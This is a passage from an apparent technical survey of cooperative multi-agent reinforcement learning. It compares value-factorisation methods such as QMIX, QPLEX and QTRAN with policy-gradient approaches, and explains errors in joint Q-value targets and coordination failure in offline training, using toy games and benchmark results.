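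An additive fit can also find an optimum if one optimal joint action dominates the data. Suppose agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 2, each in 90% of recorded plays of the XOR game. The fit gives (1, 2) a value of 0.98 and the equally good (2, 1) a value of −0.62, so the agents choose (1, 2). Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, a more flexible factorised method, on the XOR game with ε-greedy exploration. Each method learned a value of about 1 for one of the optimal joint actions.

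The theorem therefore does not show that value factorisation fails to solve the XOR game. Fu and colleagues test for actual failures in a longer task called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each must reach the other's starting point, so one has to wait. The best possible return is −0.48. Policy-gradient agents achieved this return with separate networks or with a shared network that received the agent's identity. Without that input, the shared network scored −0.64. QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, averaged over three runs that varied widely.

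These results only partly fit the theory. Although QPLEX can represent every payoff that satisfies IGM and QMIX can represent only monotonic ones, QPLEX did no better than QMIX. The comparison also changes the entire learning algorithm, including how the agents explore.

MAPPO usually shares one network among the agents, and it performed much worse with separate networks on two hard SMAC maps. The result about separate policies therefore does not directly explain its success. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a shared network without agent identities still won 92.3% of battles on MMM2 and 79.9% on 6h_vs_8z, because agents in different positions see different things and so can act differently. Identities mattered much more on 5m_vs_6m, where adding them raised the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%.

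The football results give the idea more support. Separate networks won 92.4% of easy counterattacks, compared with 79.5% for a shared network given agent identities and 40.4% for the QPLEX version of CDS. In the pass-and-shoot scenario, however, CDS won 86.8% and separate networks only 53.3%. None of these benchmarks isolates payoffs that break IGM, so the limitation described by the theorem is only one possible contributor to these results.

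### The same game with different data

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a second small game in which the best joint action satisfies IGM but factorised methods can still miss it. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

If both agents play at random, an agent that chooses A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, and one that chooses B or C earns −12/3 = −4. The overall average is −4.44. When the agents' recorded choices are independent, the best additive fit to a joint action is the sum of their averages minus the overall average. This is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 for (A, A) and −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56 for (B, B), so the agents avoid A.

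If each agent instead chooses A 90% of the time, the average payoff is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = 6 for A and −10.8 for B. The same calculation gives (A, A) a value of 7.68.

| Joint action | True payoff | Additive fit, random play | Additive fit, each agent plays A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | 7.68 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −9.12 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | −25.92 |

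The second fit is much less accurate for the safe joint actions, which it undervalues by almost 26 points, but it leads to the best choice. If the teammate plays A with probability p, choosing A earns 20p − 12 on average and choosing B earns −12p, so A looks better only when p is above 37.5%. A random teammate plays A 33.3% of the time, just below that threshold.

Son and colleagues trained VDN for 20,000 steps of fully random play. Its estimated value for (A, A) was −5.42, close to the exact fit, and its agents chose (C, B), which earns 0. QMIX's agents also avoided A. Its estimates were about −8 for the five joint actions that include A and about 0 for the other four.

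QMIX's limited representation does not fully explain its failure here. A monotonic function can value (A, A) at 8 and every other joint action at −6, for a total squared error of 288. The kind of fit that training found has an error of 320. Rashid and colleagues present the game as one whose best monotonic fit picks the wrong action, but the fit with the lower error picks the right one. Training apparently got stuck on a worse fit.

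The limitation becomes genuine in a slightly different version of the game from Tao and colleagues, where the payoff is 3 for (B, B) and 5 for (C, C). The best monotonic fit then leads the agents to (C, C) with a total error of 326, while the best one that still leads them to (A, A) has an error of 410.

### Relative overgeneralisation and exploration

The pull towards B is an example of relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers a worse action because it does better on average against teammates' varied or random actions. An independent learner makes the same mistake without value factorisation, because it compares the same two averages, −5.33 and −4.

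Replay can prolong the mistake, as in the box-lifting example, because an agent's averages still include plays from before its teammates began to cooperate.

Exploration also keeps adding joint actions in which some teammates act at random, and a factorised method has to fit the values of those joint actions too. If each agent explores 5% of the time, about 40% of joint actions include at least one random move with ten agents (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about 71% do with 24 agents.

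Son and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a resource-sharing game, where they compare VDN and QMIX with their own method, QTRAN. Ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, and the reward peaks at one particular total. All three methods reached the optimum when exploration declined during training. When the agents kept exploring fully at random, VDN and QMIX did much worse, while QTRAN learned roughly the same policy as before. The game and the algorithms were the same in both tests, so the change in results came from the data.

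More exploration can also help. In one hunting task, eight predators catch prey on a grid. Two that capture the same prey together earn 10 points, and a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty for the team. With a penalty of 2, QMIX failed in Tao and colleagues' tests when the exploration rate ε fell to its final value within 50,000 steps. It succeeded when ε took a million steps to fall and when the agents stayed fully random throughout training. With a penalty of 5, none of these schedules worked.

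A calculation for two predators next to one prey predicts this result. With six actions available, a random teammate tries to capture 1/6 of the time. At a penalty of 2, capturing is better on average if the teammate tries more than 1/7 of the time, so random data favour cooperation. At a penalty of 5, the threshold rises to 1/4, and random data favour not capturing. Once the agents have settled on not capturing and explore only 5% of the time, each tries a capture in fewer than one step in a hundred, so they almost never capture the prey together.

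### Giving good outcomes more weight

Hysteretic and lenient learning, described earlier as protection against teammates' exploration, address this problem by giving less weight to lower-than-expected results. In the 3 × 3 game with a random teammate, if an agent's learning rate for downward updates is a tenth of its rate for upward ones, its values settle around 4.67 for A and −0.57 for B, so it chooses A. A fully lenient agent ignores every downward update and learns 8 for A and 0 for B.

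Because of this optimism, a fully lenient agent cannot distinguish a teammate's mistake from bad luck. If (B, B) gave a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, the agent would value B at 10 and abandon A, although the reward for (B, B) averages 0.

Weighted QMIX applies a similar idea to the joint Q-function. Each error in the training loss gets a weight of 1 if the joint action might be the best and a smaller weight α otherwise. The optimistic version gives full weight whenever Q_tot is below its target. The central version gives full weight to joint actions that seem at least as good as the one the agents would currently choose.

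In the version of the game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5, suppose only (A, A) has full weight and α is 0.1. The fit that led the agents to (C, C) misses the value of (A, A) by 16, and its weighted error is 263. The fit that leads the agents to (A, A) gets that value exactly right, so its weighted error is 41. The training loss is now lower for the useful fit, although the mixing network is no more expressive than before.

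Weighted QMIX learns a second joint Q-function, without the monotonicity constraint, and uses it to compute the TD targets. To avoid searching all joint actions, it evaluates this function at the joint action in which each agent takes its highest-utility action. Rashid and colleagues prove that an idealised version finds the best joint action if α is small enough. Tao and colleagues dispute this guarantee with a payoff for which the method moves away from the best joint action for every α.

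In the hunting task with a penalty of 2, both versions of Weighted QMIX learned to catch prey, and they did so faster than QTRAN. QMIX, QPLEX and MADDPG failed. On SMAC, Rashid and colleagues lengthened the exploration period from 50,000 to a million steps:

- On 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, Weighted QMIX clearly beat the baselines.
- On bane_vs_bane, with 24 agents, it won with either exploration period, while QMIX did not.
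- On 6h_vs_8z, it learned a good policy only with longer exploration. QMIX did not learn one with either period, although it later did with Hu and colleagues' settings.
- On corridor, it did badly, and only QMIX with longer exploration won any battles. Changing the architecture of the second Q-function improved Weighted QMIX a great deal.

The corridor result points to a cost of the method: the second Q-function is another network that can be hard to train.

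### More expressive factorisations

QTRAN lets the joint Q-function take any form and trains the utilities separately. In a fully visible task, the utilities must add up to the joint Q-value at the agents' greedy joint action. At every other joint action, their sum must be at least the joint Q-value. In the 3 × 3 game, these conditions prevent the safe choice from being greedy. If B were greedy for both agents, their utilities at (B, B) would add up to 0, and no other joint action could have a higher sum. But (A, A) needs a sum of at least 8. Son and colleagues' trained agents found (A, A).

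QTRAN enforces these conditions only through penalties in the loss, so a trained network can violate them. In a hunting task with four predators and the largest penalty tested, QTRAN's basic version never reached a positive reward, while a variant with a stricter condition improved throughout training. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that more recent methods often outperform both versions, and that QTRAN is proven only to satisfy IGM, not to represent every function that does.

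QPLEX builds more flexibility into the formula:

Q_tot = Σ max Qᵢ + Σ wᵢ [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) − max Qᵢ ]

The bracket is zero if agent i takes its own best action and negative otherwise. The weights wᵢ are non-negative and depend on the whole joint action, so how much an agent lowers the team value by leaving its best action can depend on what the others do. Suppose that in the 3 × 3 game the maximum is 8 and each agent's utilities for B and C are 1 lower than for A. A weight of 20 then gives the correct payoff of −12 when one agent departs from A, and weights of 4 each give the correct payoff of 0 when both do.

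QPLEX can come arbitrarily close to the XOR payoff by making the weights for the second optimum small enough. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' tests, in which QPLEX's error on that game kept shrinking but never reached zero.

Training may not find the right answer even when the model can represent it. Suppose QPLEX's utilities in the 3 × 3 game currently favour B for both agents, so no joint action can have a higher value than (B, B). The true payoffs are 0 for (B, B) and 8 for (A, A), and the best compromise is to value both at 4, with weights of zero for (A, A). Errors on (A, A) then no longer change the utilities for A, so the agents keep choosing B.

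Tao and colleagues call such an outcome a suboptimal stable point. A factorised method fits its values given the joint action the agents currently prefer, and the fit may change which one they prefer. The process stops when a fit leaves the preferred joint action unchanged. Earlier proofs for these methods mostly assumed that the agents already preferred the best joint action. Tao and colleagues show that QPLEX can also stop at a poor one, even in a game that QMIX solves easily. They also analyse ResQ, which adds a separate correction that is never positive. ResQ does not get stuck at poor joint actions, but it can drift away from the best one after finding it.

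Their own method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), starts each new round from the joint action found in the previous one. In the game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5, the first round might choose the joint action worth 5. The second round trains on how much each joint action improves on 5, counting anything worse as zero. The targets are 3 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else, so the agents can easily find the best joint action. The method stops when a new round brings no improvement.

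MRVF performed best of the methods Tao and colleagues tested in the hunting task, including at a penalty of 5. But it struggled in games with five agents and eight actions each, because positive rewards were too rare to find. It also takes more computation. Every agent's network receives the joint action from the previous round, so agents have to share their intended choices before acting, which most SMAC methods do not allow.

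### Policies that depend on teammates' choices

Autoregressive policies also relax the requirement that agents act independently. The agents choose one at a time, and each sees the earlier choices. In the XOR game, the second agent can take whichever action the first did not. One policy can therefore use both solutions, while independent policies are limited to one.

Fu and colleagues test this with four agents and four actions, where the team earns a reward only if all the actions differ, as they do in 24 of the 256 joint actions. Autoregressive policies learned to use all 24, while independent policies always converged to just one. On one SMAC map, autoregressive marines learned to take turns attacking, which kept the enemy running back and forth between them until it died.

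Using several solutions matters less if the only goal is reward, because one is enough. Fu and colleagues also added autoregressive inputs to HAPPO, the PPO variant that updates agents in turn, and tested it on six football scenarios. The median win rate rose on three and fell on the other three, and results in the hardest scenarios varied so much between runs that the changes mean little. Autoregressive policies need a channel for sharing actions during play, which ACPPO avoids by using estimates of those actions.

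### Dropping the factorisation

Dec-ADQN, the method in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN* (Bhati, Kadkol et al., 2026), does not rely on IGM at all. It trains a central Q-function on the full state and every agent's history and action. The TD target uses the joint action that the agents' greedy policies would choose next. Each agent then trains its own Q-function towards the same target, using only its own history and action as input.

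Bhati and colleagues prove that if the policies stay fixed, each agent's Q-function converges to the average of the central one over the hidden parts of the state and the teammates' actions, given what the agent knows. The agents' values no longer have to combine into a joint Q-function, so the central network can represent a payoff like the XOR game's.

However, averaging over teammates brings back relative overgeneralisation. In the 3 × 3 game with random teammates, each agent would again learn −5.33 for A and −4 for B. With exact calculations and one agent updated at a time, the method is guaranteed to converge to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. But the safe choice (B, B) meets that condition, since an agent that switches to A alone lowers the team's payoff from 0 to −12.

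With five runs per method, Dec-ADQN matched or beat independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all five layouts of a cooperative cooking game. Its advantage was largest where the agents had to pass ingredients or share narrow paths. In one layout, the agents learned to pass ingredients across a counter in only some runs, and walked around it in the others. Dec-ADQN did worse than factorised methods on the two SMACv2 maps. Bhati and colleagues suggest that the randomised battles make each agent average over too many situations. They did not compare Dec-ADQN with PPO.

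The cooking results also show that more expressive factorisation does not reliably improve performance. In the layout with the counter, VDN was the only baseline to earn any reward, although QMIX and QPLEX can represent every payoff that VDN can.

### Expressiveness on harder benchmarks

Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX generally did worse than QMIX on SMAC. With a small tolerance for ties, QTRAN came last on five maps, QPLEX on three, Weighted QMIX on two and QMIX on one.

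The reward structure helps explain these failures. On 3s_vs_5z, damage to enemies accounts for 750 of the 1,000 points available, so one agent's poor choice reduces the team's reward only slightly. Tao and colleagues also describe two agents that must choose which of three enemies to attack, one of which is already weakened. The team earns the most when both attack the same target, so the payoff is not monotonic. But against a random teammate, attacking the weak enemy earns 0.875 on average, compared with 0.775 for either of the others. QMIX finds the best joint action because the action with the highest average is also part of it.

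Extra flexibility therefore helps little here and creates problems of its own. Tao and colleagues attribute Weighted QMIX's weaker results partly to its second Q-function, which barely distinguished between actions, and partly to its low weights, which in effect discard data. Replacing that network and changing how the agents explored narrowed the gap on 3s_vs_5z. MRVF did best on more maps than any other method, but its advantage over a single-round version was slight on SMAC. Tao and colleagues think the gain on SMAC came from agents seeing one another's intended actions.

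PPO has no joint Q-function to misrepresent, but it can also fail on payoffs where cooperation is risky. In the 3 × 3 game, two separate policies that start at random each play A 33.3% of the time, below the 37.5% threshold. The exact gradient lowers the probability of A for both agents, which makes A even less attractive, and they end with a reward of 0 instead of 8. The XOR game is easier for policy gradients because any joint action that neither agent can improve by changing only its own action is optimal.

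Tao and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when MAPPO also did badly in the hunting task with a large penalty for failed captures. They attribute this to policies settling where no agent gains by changing alone. On such tasks, switching from a factorised Q-function to PPO removes the representation problem but makes agents no more likely to be the first to attempt a capture.

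## Estimating the value of joint actions nobody has tried

Even a joint Q-function that can represent every payoff is trained on targets that depend on the network's own estimates. Li and colleagues argue that inaccurate targets limit off-policy methods more than the restricted form of factored value functions does. Each TD target includes the estimated value of the team's next joint action, but in a large team, the replay buffer often contains no example of that joint action.

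### Three parts of the error

Li and colleagues split the gap between a learned Q-value and the optimal one into three terms:

Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a) = [ Q(s, a) − y ] + [ y − ŷ ] + [ ŷ − Q\*(s, a) ]

Here a is a joint action and Q\* is the Q-function of the best joint policy. The learner trains towards the target y, and ŷ is the target it would compute if its estimate for the next state were accurate.

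- **Target approximation error**, Q(s, a) − y, is the distance between the network's output and its target. It comes from incomplete training, or from a network that cannot represent the target.
- **Target estimation error**, y − ŷ, is the error in the target itself.
- **Optimality difference**, ŷ − Q\*(s, a), remains because the current policy is not yet the best one.

Suppose the learned value is 13, its target was 12.5, an accurate target would have been 9, and the optimal value is 10. The three errors are then 0.5, 3.5 and −1. A more expressive network could remove only the 0.5.

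Target approximation error concerns a joint action drawn from the buffer, so the team has taken it at least once. Target estimation error concerns Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action with the highest current Q-value in the next state, and the team may never have taken a′ there. Most research on value factorisation has addressed the first error, often in one-step games like those in the previous section. Target estimation error cannot occur in these games because the target is the reward.

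### Joint actions missing from the buffer

Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state. If they acted at random, they would need about 1.2 million visits to a single state to try every joint action.

A network can fill some gaps in the data by generalising, but Li and colleagues argue that this works better for states than for actions. Two nearby positions have similar coordinates, so the value of one helps the network estimate the value of the other. Discrete actions usually enter the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action. This makes any two actions equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't show that moving north is more like moving east than attacking.

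PPO does not need to estimate values for the other 99,999 joint actions because its value function does not take actions as input. The value function can still be wrong about unfamiliar states.

Li and colleagues measured the proportion of pairs (s′, a′) used in each update that were absent from the replay buffer. This proportion quickly fell to zero with one agent, but with more agents a substantial share of the targets relied on absent pairs. They also compared the errors of a central Q-function and of QMIX, and found that target estimation error was larger than target approximation error and did not shrink much during training.

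Missing joint actions do harm only to the extent that the Q-function generalises badly, so the number missing does not measure how wrong the estimates are. A joint action counts as missing whether it differs from a recorded one in a single agent's move or in every agent's move. The coin game with 27 agents has about 134 million joint actions, yet VDN can value them all from 28 suitable plays. In the box-lifting game, VDN goes wrong even if the buffer contains all four joint actions.

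The number of agents whose actions differ from the data also matters. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) studies learning from a fixed dataset and replaces only some of the recorded actions when computing a target. If the agents that produced the data acted independently, the error in the estimated values grows only linearly with the number of agents whose actions change.

The comparison of error sizes is stronger evidence for the diagnosis because it concerns the errors themselves. However, its "accurate" target is also an estimate, since it comes from another fitted network.

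### Extrapolation error and overestimation

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) defines extrapolation error as the error that arises when the dataset does not match the states and actions that the current policy would visit. Its causes include missing data and too few examples. If the Mars rover's buffer held one attempt at the steep slope, and that attempt succeeded, the slope's estimated value would be 10 instead of 0.

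The maximum in the target causes overestimation, which can occur even when the agent has tried every action. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is 5.82 on average. More data would reduce both the errors and the overestimate.

Now suppose that nine of the estimates are exactly 5 and the agent has never tried the tenth action. If the network estimates its value at 9, the target uses 9, however much data the agent collects on the other nine actions. If the network estimates it at 1, the maximum is still 5 and the target stays correct.

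Overestimation and extrapolation error can compound because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the maximum favours optimistic errors and may also pick an action outside the data. Extrapolation error can occur without a maximum. MADDPG takes the next joint action from the agents' current policies, and that joint action may also be missing from the buffer. Li and colleagues use the broader term "target estimation error" because analyses of overestimation usually assume evenly distributed errors, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for joint actions nobody has tried.

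Overestimation can also get worse with more agents. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* with Q-values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for every joint action. Each Q-value has an expected value of 0.5, but with n agents and K actions each, the expected maximum is Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + 1). With ten actions, that is 0.909 for one agent and 0.990 for two, so in this example the overestimate relative to 0.5 quickly approaches its limit of 0.5.

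Overestimation can still grow with value factorisation. In VDN, each agent takes the maximum over its own noisy utilities, and the overestimates add up. Five agents, each with the ten equally good actions described above, would overestimate the next joint value by about 4.1.

QMIX's mixing network can amplify the error further. Suppose a target is too high by Δ. According to a derivation in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, one update of the utilities with learning rate α then raises Q_tot by roughly

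2αΔ × Σ (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ)²

With five agents, α = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the increase is 0.1 if every derivative is 1. If every derivative is 10, the increase is 10, which is ten times the original error.

Pan and colleagues observed such growth in a particle task where three slow predators chase a faster prey. QMIX's value estimates grew without bound and its performance collapsed, while the derivatives of the mixing network rose throughout training. Standard single-agent remedies did not solve the problem:

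- QMIX already used Double DQN, which chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another.
- Clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two estimates, slowed the growth of the utilities, but the mixing derivatives kept rising.
- A penalty on those derivatives kept them small early in training, but the utilities grew instead.

Penalizing value estimates for departing from the return the team actually earned did stop the explosion. Pan and colleagues also replaced the maximum with a softmax, an average that gives higher-valued joint actions more weight. To save computation, they averaged only over the greedy joint action and those in which a single agent deviates from it. With five agents and ten actions each, the average covers 46 of the 100,000 joint actions.

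The restricted average also performed better than a softmax over all joint actions, and training took 5.2 hours instead of 10.7. Pan and colleagues attribute the better performance to more reliable value estimates, because ε-greedy agents try joint actions close to the greedy one more often. This suggests that extrapolation error matters even where overestimation is the obvious problem. *QSIM* (2026) uses the same kind of near-greedy set and weights its candidate targets by how similar the actions are.

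### Why playing on may not correct the error

A single agent that overestimates an action will tend to choose it, receive less reward than expected and reduce its estimate. Online learning therefore corrects many overestimates. This correction is less certain with value factorisation, because each agent chooses actions using its own utilities rather than the joint Q-function directly.

Li and colleagues call a factorisation "error propagation consistent" if overestimating the Q-value of a joint action also makes every agent overestimate its part of that action. They argue that this holds if and only if the mixing is monotonic, because the joint TD error is multiplied by ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ when it is passed back to each agent's utility Qᵢ.

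Suppose the target is too high, exceeding Q_tot by 4, and the step size is 0.2. If the derivatives of Q_tot with respect to two agents' utilities are 1 and 0.5, those utilities rise by 0.8 and 0.4. Both agents become more likely to repeat their recorded actions, so the team returns to the situation and can discover the true outcome. If the second agent's derivative is −0.5 instead, its utility falls by 0.4. That agent may then switch to another action, leaving the wrong estimate uncorrected and allowing it to distort other targets.

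This is a reason to prefer QMIX to more expressive methods, and it fits their weaker results on SMAC. But the argument is limited, because any factorisation that satisfies IGM ensures that the agents choose the joint action with the highest Q_tot once they reach a given state. Monotonicity matters for whether they return to that state. Monotonic mixing also did not stop QMIX's values from growing far too large in Pan and colleagues' predator experiments.

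Self-correction does little for underestimated joint actions, because the agents have no reason to try them. With ten actions and a 5% exploration rate, an agent randomly explores any particular action once in 200 steps on average. If a joint action requires five agents to deviate from their usual choices at the same time, they would try it about once in 320 billion steps.

Errors can persist in QPLEX. When its joint-action weight wᵢ for agent i exceeds 1, raising that agent's highest utility lowers Q_tot for joint actions in which the agent takes any other action, so the mixing is not monotonic.

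Li and colleagues found that the mean and spread of these weights stayed small during training, while the largest weight kept growing. After about 5 million steps, QPLEX's win rate dropped sharply. They attribute this to errors building up in the weights of rarely visited joint actions, since giving a joint action a large weight does not make the agents more likely to try it.

### Longer returns

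The first of Li and colleagues' three remedies relies less on the estimated next value by using λ-returns, which include more of the observed rewards. For a fixed error in the estimates, they derive a bound on the accumulated error that is proportional to

γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this factor is 99 at λ = 0, 59.4 at λ = 0.4 and 19.8 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 1 it is 0, because the target no longer contains an estimate. The factor also grows with γ. In their football experiments, γ was 0.999, which makes the factor about 200 even at λ = 0.8.

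The bound leaves out the bias from old policies, whose actions produced the later rewards. On two SMACv2 maps, larger values of λ sped up QMIX's early learning but sometimes led to worse results later. Li and colleagues therefore reduce λ during training:

λ(k) = λ\* + (1 − λ\*) / (1 + 10k/T)

where k is the current step, T is the total number of steps and λ\* is the value that the schedule approaches. If λ\* is 0.2, λ starts at 1, falls to 0.6 after a tenth of training and ends at about 0.27. The learner relies most on observed rewards early on, when its network is least accurate.

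### Averaged targets

The second remedy is to train several sets of utilities and average them when computing the target. If M networks make independent errors with equal variance, averaging divides the variance of the error by M. With eight networks, a standard deviation of 2 falls to about 0.71. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by a mixing formula that cannot represent the payoff.

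Li and colleagues average only the utilities in QMIX. The mixing network receives the state but not the actions, and training several mixing networks did not help.

They also tested a more pessimistic target, which takes the minimum over a random subset of ten networks. On three SMACv2 maps with five units on each side, greater pessimism lowered the average win rate after 3 million steps, with values ranging from 58.4% down to 49.2%. They argue that online learning with monotonic mixing can correct optimistic errors, so the extra pessimism only slows learning.

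*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* reports the opposite for a similar method, which takes minimums over both utilities and joint Q-functions and adds a penalty on the mixing network. The method stabilised learning on three particle tasks and four noisy versions of SMAC maps, where plain QMIX badly overestimated values. On 5m_vs_6m, neither the minimums nor the penalty worked alone.

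The different conditions may explain the disagreement. The particle experiments used one-step targets on tasks prone to runaway values, while Li and colleagues used λ-returns, which already limit how far estimation errors spread. Pessimism seems to help when overestimation is severe but harm performance otherwise.

### Fewer distinct joint actions

The third remedy, restricted action representation, limits how many joint actions the Q-function can give different values. For MADDPG, a small network maps every joint action to a short discrete code, and the joint Q-function receives this code instead of the action itself. All joint actions with the same code share one value, so data about one also inform the estimates for the others.

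With four agents and five actions each, Li and colleagues report reducing 625 joint actions to 16. They describe the code as five variables with two options each, which would give 32, but either number is far below 625. A continuous code did not improve performance. This supports their explanation, because a continuous code can still give each joint action its own value. However, the method cannot distinguish joint actions that share a code, even if one earns a large reward and another a penalty.

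The restriction for QPLEX is simpler, with a sigmoid function keeping every weight between 0 and 1. This removes the extreme weights and made training much more stable on SMACv2. The bounded version can still represent some non-monotonic payoffs. To represent the 3 × 3 game from the previous section, it would need utilities for B and C that are 20 lower than for A, with a weight of 1 when only one agent chooses A and 0.2 each when neither does.

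### What the improved methods were compared with

QMIX with annealed λ-returns and eight averaged networks beat standard QMIX on every SMACv2 map. In the ablations, larger ensembles consistently helped, annealing λ generally helped, and combining the two worked best.

Li and colleagues also improved MADDPG and FACMAC, which combines MADDPG's approach with a QMIX-style factorisation, on four SMAC maps. The gains were largest on the two hardest maps, where standard MADDPG usually fails to learn. They ran the improved QMIX on four football scenarios and tested versions of VDN and QPLEX on 12 SMACv2 maps.

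All these tests compare an improved method with its own base version. MAPPO appears only in the earlier comparison of team sizes on the "spread" task, which did not include the improved methods. The experiments therefore show that better targets help off-policy learning, but not whether they close the gap with PPO.

Larger networks have had mixed effects on QMIX. In Li and colleagues' tests on two SMACv2 maps, QMIX did worse as its hidden layers grew from 64 to 128 and 256 units. They suggest that larger networks extrapolate less reliably. The drop in performance also rules out the idea that their averaged networks helped merely by adding parameters. In Hu and colleagues' SMAC tests, however, wider layers helped QMIX.

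*Adaptive TD-Lambda for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a related remedy, which has been compared with MAPPO. The method sets λ separately for each transition instead of lowering it on a fixed schedule. It keeps a large buffer of older play and a buffer of recent play one-fiftieth the size, and trains a network to tell them apart. The network's output, between 0 and 1, serves as λ, so play that looks recent gets a longer return.

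In the earlier λ-return example, with a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9, an estimate of 10 and an observed return of 6, a transition that looks recent might get λ = 0.9 and a target of 6.76, while one that looks old might get λ = 0.1 and a target of 9.64.

Deng and colleagues ran 23 SMAC maps for 2 million steps. The table gives average win rates in percent on six of the harder maps.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with adaptive λ | MAPPO |
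|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 38.2 | 89.8 | 43.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 1.5 | 57.0 | 11.0 |
| corridor | 25.0 | 45.4 | 33.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 11.9 | 32.5 | 0.1 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 51.2 | 72.8 | 58.2 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 38.3 | 92.9 | 96.2 |

Adaptive QMIX scored higher than MAPPO on 15 of the 23 maps, lower on six and the same on two. This is an advantage in sample efficiency when training steps are limited. MAPPO did far better on 6h_vs_8z when Yu and colleagues trained it for up to 10 million steps. Part of adaptive QMIX's gain over standard QMIX may come from its learning rate, which was twice as high.

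In football, by contrast, MAPPO's average scores over 50 million steps ranged from 0.49 to 0.95 across six scenarios, while QMIX never scored above 0.17. Adaptive λ improved QMIX only marginally, but using it to train MAPPO's value function raised the score in five of the six scenarios. Deng and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure mainly to rare rewards, since the team earns one only when it scores a goal. Longer returns alone evidently do not solve that problem.

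Adaptive λ also brought little improvement on SMACv2. The battles vary so much that stored transitions rarely recur, which drives λ towards 0 and reduces the method to ordinary one-step learning. MAPPO performed best by a wide margin on the map with five zerg units on each side, although other studies found QMIX ahead on SMACv2 overall.

Adaptive λ also sped up learning in a battle with a single agent on each side, where there are no joint actions to extrapolate to. An improvement from longer returns is therefore weak evidence that untried joint actions caused the original difficulty. Averaging reduces noise from any source, so its benefits are also weak evidence for this. Of the three remedies, restricting the action representation is the most specific test, because it changes only how the Q-function treats joint actions.

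GPAE, Kim and colleagues' per-agent estimator, avoids learning a Q-function directly. It gains a lot from stored data, which is consistent with joint Q-values being a larger obstacle than old data, at least when the data are only slightly old.

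## Learning only from recorded play

Offline reinforcement learning is off-policy learning from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. Agents that keep playing can act on a wrong estimate, see the result and correct the estimate, so new data may hide a flaw in the learning rule. Offline training exposes the flaw because the agents can't make these corrections.

### Best response under data

MADDPG and similar methods use a joint Q-function to improve each agent's policy. To update one agent, the learner takes a recorded situation, replaces that agent's action with the one its current policy would choose, and keeps the teammates' recorded actions. It then moves that agent's policy in the direction that raises the Q-value. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) call this "best response under data" in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*. Each agent learns the best reply to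 what its teammates did in the dataset, even if their current policies would act differently.

A one-step game demonstrates the danger. Two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and both receive the product xy as their reward. Suppose the recorded plays all have x near 1 and y near −1, so the reward is about −1, the worst possible. The best reply to y = −1 is x = −1, and the best reply to x = 1 is y = 1. Either change alone would raise the reward to 1. But both agents change, so they end at x = −1 and y = 1, where the reward is −1 again.

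More training does not help. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the learner takes y from the data, so every update lowers x and raises y. Suppose the policies are at x = 0.2 and y = −0.1. With current actions, the slopes would be −0.1 for x and 0.2 for y, so y would soon become positive while x was still positive, and both would then rise to 1. The recorded actions instead push them to (−1, 1).

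Tilbury and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function exactly, so the failure can occur without extrapolation error or a mixing formula that misrepresents the payoff.

Broad data do not prevent this failure either. In another test, the recorded actions were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and happened to average −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. These tiny averages fixed the direction of every update, so policies from three different starting points all moved towards positive x and negative y. With actions limited to between −1 and 1, even a pair that started at (0.5, 0.5) and earned 0.25 would end at (1, −1).

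The damage depends on how strongly the agents' actions interact. If the reward is x + y, its slope with respect to each agent's action is always 1, so the teammate's recorded actions don't affect learning. If the reward is −(x − y)², each agent moves to its teammate's average recorded action. With recorded averages of 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, x moves to −0.5 and y moves to 0.5, so the actions still don't match.

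Tilbury and colleagues also study a game they call Twin Peaks:

R = −(x² + y²) − 4x²y² + 5xy

The best joint actions (x, y) are (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61), which earn 0.56. If the data are centred on zero, the agents converge to (0, 0), however many plays the dataset contains. If the data are centred on the positive peak, the formula gives the right answer only when every recorded play is exactly at the peak. With a standard deviation of 1 around the peak, both agents settle at 0.24 and earn 0.15. More varied data make the result worse because each agent prepares for actions that its teammate would no longer take.

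### Recorded or current teammates

MADDPG makes the same update in online training, taking the teammates' actions from the replay buffer. Lowe and colleagues argue that recorded joint actions make the learning problem stationary, but their argument applies to the Q-function and does not justify this update.

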